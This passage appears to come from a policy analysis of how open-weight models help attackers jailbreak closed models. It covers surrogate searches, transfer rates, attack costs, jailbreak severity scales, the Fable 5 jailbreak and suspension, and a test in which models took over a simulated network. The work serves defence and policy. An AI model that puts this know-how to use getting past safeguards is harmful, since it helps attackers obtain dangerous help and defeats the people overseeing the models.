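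Open siblings could become more common. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, would protect AI companies from antitrust liability when they cooperate on security. In return, the companies would release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. A transfer test would fit well in those evaluations.

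### An open copy of a safeguard classifier

Publishing an exact copy of a classifier that protects a closed model would probably help attackers more than publishing another language model. UK AISI's search could use only whether the classifier blocked each attempt, but an attacker with a downloaded copy could also see the classifier's confidence and compute gradients. The attacker could run the search privately and send only the finished text to the company.

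An exact copy could save an attacker a lot. On the earlier assumptions, UK AISI's search would use up 3,300 accounts if the company enforced its bans, and a jailbreak written by hand would cost at least $29,000. With an exact copy, the search itself would use up no accounts, but the attacker would still have to get past the main model's refusals and any monitoring of its answers.

There is little direct evidence on this. Zingg and colleagues cite earlier work in which access to a model's guardrails raised the success rate of attacks. It is unknown how much an open copy of a leading company's production classifier would help attackers.

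Open classifiers also help companies that build products on open models, since these companies need filters and many can't afford to develop their own. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider such filters very valuable to release alongside open models, though anyone running the model can switch them off. A company could publish one classifier and protect its own product with another, trained separately. If it only fine-tuned the published one, attacks might still carry over, as they often do between a language model and its fine-tuned versions.

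### A much better attack writer

A large open model could also help attackers by writing better jailbreaks. The formula from Panfilov and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much. In the earlier example, a writer that matched its target's exam score of 80% succeeded on about 31% of requests. A new open model that scores 85% would succeed on about 45%. The attacker would then have to run the search on about 2.2 requests per success instead of 3.2, which is roughly 30% less searching.

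There is no such saving if the attacker can already get an equally capable closed model to write the attacks. A general-purpose model that writes much better jailbreaks than its predecessors is probably also better at doing harmful work itself, so direct misuse would usually still matter most in deciding whether to release it.

A model trained specifically to attack other models is different, because releasing its weights would let attackers use it without having to train it themselves. OpenAI used a great deal of computing power to train GPT-Red, which is one such model. A model like this might be of little use for most other crimes, so a test of direct misuse could miss the danger.

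### How developers have decided

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested the models for direct misuse by retraining versions of them for harmful purposes, as a malicious user might. It reported that these versions didn't reach its thresholds for high capability, according to Bengio and colleagues. This is a sensible way to test open weights, because a developer has to assume that someone will remove the refusals. The developer also can't correct a mistake once people have downloaded the weights. Casper and colleagues contrast gpt-oss-120B, which had more than 3 million downloads a month, with a faulty update to the closed GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew.

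As described, the test measured what the altered models could do themselves, so it would not have shown whether they helped people attack other models. In September 2025, Transluce published attacks it had developed on the smaller gpt-oss model that also worked on several closed models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same month as gpt-oss, so it was in a good position to test whether attacks developed on gpt-oss worked on GPT-5. A high success rate might not have changed the decision to release gpt-oss, since attackers can also find jailbreaks by querying GPT-5 directly.

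Some measures against direct misuse of open-weight models, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, may do little to stop attacks on closed models. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, although Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one form of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. A model that knows little about pathogens is less useful to someone planning a biological attack, but it could still write persuasive jailbreaks or help an attacker practise getting past refusals.

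The same may be true of recent Chinese models. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Panfilov and colleagues found that skill at writing jailbreaks correlates most strongly with performance in the social sciences, so removing hacking skills may leave that skill intact. Alibaba announced its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, which prevents attackers from downloading a copy to misuse directly or to practice attacks on privately.

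The public accounts of these decisions cover what the released model could do, but not whether it could help people attack other models. The companies may still have considered such attacks privately or in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will test and protect more capable models.

### The argument about defence

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. CBS News reports that they acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models help people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed that open weights would help people build better safeguards. He thought they were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to build.

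Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

Open weights help researchers. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles) identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that require access to the weights. Some of this work also protects closed models, since their developers often adopt safety techniques from open ones, as Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025. Much of what researchers know about transfer also comes from experiments on downloaded models. For instance, Angell and colleagues needed to record models' internal activity to compare how the models represent text.

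Amodei's doubt is more persuasive about protecting the open models themselves. Zingg and colleagues explain that language models are much harder to repair than ordinary software because quick fixes are unreliable and retraining from scratch is expensive. Even a good fix doesn't reach copies people have already downloaded, and an attacker has no reason to install it. If researchers find a flaw that open and closed models share, only the closed model's provider can block it for every user.

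Hugging Face gave the companies an example of defensive use. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, Hugging Face tried to reverse-engineer the attack with leading closed models. Safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified the work as an attempt to exploit a system and blocked it, CBS News reports, so Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate.

A company could reduce such mistakes by giving trusted defenders access to a less restricted model. But it would have to vet them before an emergency, and many organisations don't know in advance that they will need this access. Open models are available immediately, and NTIA adds that defenders can use them without sending sensitive data to another company. Stricter classifiers on closed models block more legitimate security work, which makes open models more valuable as a fallback.

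Hugging Face's experience is a strong argument against banning capable open models. It is weaker evidence on whether a developer should release a new one, since the models Hugging Face needed already existed. Defenders would gain from a new release mainly if it were more capable, which would also make it more useful to attackers.

### What governments are considering

In 2024, NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restricting open weights nor showed that restrictions would never be appropriate. It recommended that the US government monitor the risks, including by tracking how long open models take to match closed ones. In December 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged US lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, partly because they lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

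China proposed something more restrictive in October 2026, when it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). The criteria for controlled models include training that takes 10²⁶ operations, a size of at least two trillion parameters, and a world top-ten ranking on relevant leaderboards. The commerce ministry said the controls would not cover access through APIs and apps. Consultation on the draft ran until 15 November.

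Rules like these address direct misuse of the most capable models. They would do little about the small models that attackers use as surrogates or to write attacks. Qwen3-8B, for example, is far below the size threshold, and people outside China have already downloaded it. Extending the controls to small models would add little protection for closed models, because attackers could keep using the copies they have. It would also cut off researchers and businesses from new small models.

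## What follows for spending on safeguards

Whatever governments decide about open weights, the company behind a closed model can choose which kinds of attack to make harder. The best choice depends partly on how much open-weight surrogates help attackers.

### Which routes each measure makes dearer

The table rates five ways to spend more on safeguards. The ratings are rough judgements based on how well each has worked in published tests.

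| Measure | Route it makes dearer | Value if surrogates help little | Value if surrogates help a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters for optimized strings | Replayed token strings | Very low | Low |
| Better classifiers | Every route that ends at the closed model | High | High |
| Monitoring across accounts | Query-only searches, long searches by hand | High | Moderate |
| Identity checks | Routes that use up many accounts | Moderate | Low |
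| Faster patching | Repeated use of a finished jailbreak | Moderate | High |

Filters for optimized token strings are the worst use of safeguard spending. They block attacks that rarely worked on recent closed models anyway, and they miss attacks written in ordinary language. A company might still run one cheaply for extra warning.

Better classifiers help in both cases because an attack practised on a surrogate still has to get past them. Suppose a practised conversation works with probability *p*, and a new classifier blocks a share *b* of the attempts that would have worked. The attacker then needs on average

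$$n = \frac{1}{p\,(1-b)}$$

attempts per success. Conversations practised on gpt-oss-120B worked on GPT-5 70% of the time, or once in 1.4 attempts. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, which means they blocked about 95% of the attacks that would have worked. A classifier that did as well against the practised conversations would raise the 1.4 attempts to about 28. For 50 harmful requests, the attacker would have to send about 1,400 prompts instead of 70. If the company flagged 95% of them and closed accounts after 100 flags, that would take 14 accounts instead of one.

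The calculation treats attempts as independent. In practice, a classifier that blocks a conversation once will usually block it again, so the attacker would have to write a new one. Either way, the failures the attacker had hidden by practicing privately would start to appear in the company's logs.

Monitoring and identity checks mostly raise the cost of searching on the company's own servers. If identity checks raised the cost of an account from $1 to $100, the direct search for answers to 50 ordinary requests would go from $525 to $3,000 on the earlier assumptions. With a surrogate, the same project would go from $108 to $207. For UK AISI's search against Anthropic's classifiers, 3,300 accounts at $100 each would cost $330,000, a thousand times the API fees. These measures are valuable against query-only attacks, but they also give attackers a stronger reason to practise on an open model.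 A company that expects this would gain more from looking for repeated harmful answers than for long runs of failed prompts.

The company can also search open models for jailbreaks before attackers do. The search on gpt-oss-120B costs perhaps $100 in rented hardware. A company could repeat it on each strong new open model, test the jailbreaks it finds on its own product, and train its classifiers on the ones that work.

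### Faster patching

A patch shortens the life of a jailbreak. If finding one costs *C* and it works for *T* days, an attacker who wants access for *D* days pays roughly

$$C \cdot \frac{D}{T}$$

At $1,000 per jailbreak, a year of access costs about $4,000 if each jailbreak lasts 90 days and $52,000 if each lasts a week. A surrogate that halves *C* cancels the effect of patching twice as fast, so patching speed matters more when surrogates help a lot. Patching speed doesn't affect an attacker who needs only a single answer.

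The company has to learn of a jailbreak before it can fix it, and a replayed attack may leave few traces, so outside reports are especially useful. Reporting works badly, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated response. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some of them, but the non-disclosure agreements for their biological and chemical bounties don't clearly allow a finder to warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. This gap matters particularly when attackers use open models as surrogates, because attacks practised on one open model have worked on several companies' products.

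Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. They want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company and set a limited period for repairs before publication.

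### Two scales for rating a jailbreak

A company that receives many jailbreak reports has to decide which to fix first. Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for this purpose in July 2026. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, with comments open until 21 December. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* notes how similar the two are. Both cover only hacking and use four scores.

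| What the score covers | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Top score for expert-level output, or a large boost to experts, with severe consequences | 3 if the model hacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Breadth | 0 if it works on a single vulnerability | 0 for one action or target, 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of use | Higher if the user needs less skill with language models | 0 if an expert has to steer it, 3 if a novice can start an automated attack |
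| Ease of discovery | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted finder keeps it secret, top score if public | 0 if it takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure, 3 if anyone can look it up |

On Anthropic's scale, the four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak exposes an unknown critical flaw in widely used software or will take a long time to fix.

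Capability gain counts most on both scales. If it is zero, Anthropic rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy or widespread it is. In the Forum's framework, capability gain sets upper and lower limits on the final rating. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, but is a matter for ordinary security practice.

Open models can raise some of these scores and lower others. An open model that is a good surrogate for the closed one makes jailbreaks easier to discover, which raises the rating. An open model that can do the harmful work itself reduces the capability gain from a jailbreak, which can cancel out the other scores.

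### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component of a vast number of Java programs. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers, and it became public in December 2021. In Anthropic's example, a jailbroken model that found the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have provided a large capability gain, and the jailbreak would count as severe. The same finding today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell and the model would add nothing.

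Open models can lower a rating in the same way. Suppose that in July 2026 someone had jailbroken a public model as good at building exploits as Claude Mythos Preview. Open models were well behind then, so the capability gain would have been high. Once GLM-5.3 came out in August, the same jailbreak would have rated much lower, although neither the closed model nor the prompt had changed.

This is a sensible way to set priorities, since fixing the jailbreak in September would deny attackers less than fixing it in July. But the rating doesn't measure danger, since GLM-5.3's release lowered it while giving more people the means to build exploits. If companies compare each jailbreak only with the latest tools, each small step in a long series could also look harmless. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline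 an open question.

Companies could also make this choice in their own interest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support a shared scale but point out that companies grade their own jailbreaks and gain from understating them. A company could understate a jailbreak by counting an expensive or unreliable open model as an equal alternative. An outside grader could check this by running the same task on the open model.

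Better open models should change what a company blocks, too. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. Finding vulnerabilities that those models can also find is "low-risk dual use", which Anthropic would mostly like to allow. As open models improve, more requests fall into this low-risk category, and the company could block fewer.

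### The Fable 5 suspension

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model that has fewer safeguards and is meant for a few trusted partners. Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, the order also covered Anthropic's non-citizen staff.

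Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Better identity checks might have kept them available to Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's summary, advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need such checks.

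Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what Amazon had shown. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. Given these results, the jailbreak would probably have scored zero for capability gain and been rated CJS-0. Anthropic ran the tests and wrote the scale after losing 18 days of business to the order, so it is not a neutral judge. But the security professionals who signed the letter about Fable 5 made much the same argument.

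To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The fix, a new classifier, blocks additional harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic already sets Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only this "safety margin" and not the dangerous requests beyond it. That margin was unusually wide for Fable 5 even before the fix. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained of blocked questions about basic biology and tighter limits on coding. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so many users get an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal.

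Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of additional harmless requests the new classifier blocks, so this example uses made-up numbers. Suppose a company receives 10 million coding requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A wider margin catches 20 more of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks another 0.5% of the rest, or about 50,000. That is 2,500 harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful one caught. This may be worthwhile if those 20 requests would have produced exploits that no other model could build, but if an open model would have answered all 20, the company has inconvenienced its users for almost no benefit.

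### The weakest-provider argument

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside its leaderboard. Version 1.0 lists common jailbreak techniques and ways of combining them. Timm and colleagues say every frontier model should largely withstand attacks that cheap automated searches can find. A company can meet the standard with publicly described defences that several competitors already use, so if its model fails, attackers can break it with techniques those competitors already stop. The standard leaves out other jailbreaks and other kinds of harm, so passing doesn't make a model secure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services.

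The case for a shared minimum is that an attacker refused by one model can turn to another. Let *k*ₘ be the capability of model *m*, and *C*ₘ the cost of getting harmful help from it. An attacker who needs capability *q* pays

$$P(q) = \min_{m:\; k_m \ge q} C_m$$

An attacker who can use any of the four models FAR.AI tested needs to spend only $58 to jailbreak Grok 4.5, and stronger safeguards on Claude Fable 5 don't change that. If Grok 4.5's safeguards matched Gemini 3.1 Pro's, the cost would rise only to $278. Both of those models need stronger safeguards before the cost reaches thousands of dollars.

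The same formula covers unrestricted open models, with *C*ₘ as the cost of getting and running the model. A standard for closed models can therefore do little about tasks that a good open model can already handle. If only one company's model is capable enough for a task, the attacker's cost depends on that company's safeguards, not its competitors'. The argument is strongest when several closed models can do something that no open model can.

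Switching models involves some effort and risk for an attacker. FAR.AI describes a race in which the attacker finds a weak model, gives up or attracts enough attention to get caught. Companies could improve their chances of catching attackers by sharing what they see, and the Frontier Model Forum has already arranged for its members to exchange information about jailbreaks. But some determined users clearly do switch, as the biology platform and Zhipu did when Claude's safeguards hindered them and they moved to models with weaker ones.

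A company with weak safeguards also has too little incentive to fix them, because it pays the full cost of better classifiers while other people bear much of the harm from misuse. This is a reason to require a minimum standard instead of relying on a published ranking.

### What a few months of delay are worth

Sceptics can argue that safeguards on closed models are a poor investment because open models soon catch up. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports UK AISI's finding that the lag in hacking shrank from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Once open models catch up, a classifier on a closed model withholds little that attackers can't get by downloading an open one. It still blocks requests from harmless users, including defenders like Hugging Face.

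The opposing view is that even a short delay justifies spending on safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period when defenders can use advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same capabilities. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the models that defenders would use, but the argument fits the head start that Mythos Preview gave selected defenders before GLM-5.3 came out.

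A UK AISI test from December 2026 shows how much AI models' ability to attack networks can improve in a few months. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research part of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Sol was one of the leading models in FAR.AI's July tests, and Astra began to roll out in September. The typical run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, but took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

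The test conditions favoured the models. UK AISI had switched off their safeguards, no human defenders watched the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. A real company might have stopped them. Still, the change from complete failure to complete success suggests that safeguards on the newest models block access to capabilities that an attacker can't get from older models.

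Both arguments fit into one rough formula. Let *h* be the harm per month that attackers could do with what the closed model offers beyond open ones, *s* the share of that harm that safeguards prevent, and *L* the number of months until an open model catches up. The value of the safeguards on one model is then about

$$V \approx s \cdot h \cdot L$$

The midpoints of UK AISI's estimated ranges imply that *L* in hacking fell from 8 months to 5.5, which cuts *V* by 31% if nothing else changes. If *h* rose by half over the same period, *V* would be slightly higher than before. Competitors with weak safeguards reduce *s*, because people blocked from misusing one model can misuse a competitor's instead.

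The formula also suggests that strict safeguards are worth most when each new frontier model is released and lose value as open models catch up. A company could then relax them for older models, which would spare users some false refusals. It should do this separately for each kind of harm, since open models may catch up faster in some fields than in others.

Better measurements could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers could measure how many of the flaws that defenders find are repaired before an open model can exploit them. If most go unrepaired for a year, a four-month delay protects little. They could also measure how often blocked users give up and how often they get the same help elsewhere, which companies could estimate by comparing records of banned accounts. The most direct test would give skilled people the same hacking task, some with a jailbroken frontier model and others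 with the best unrestricted open model, and compare how far they get. UK AISI's Zero Energy didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.
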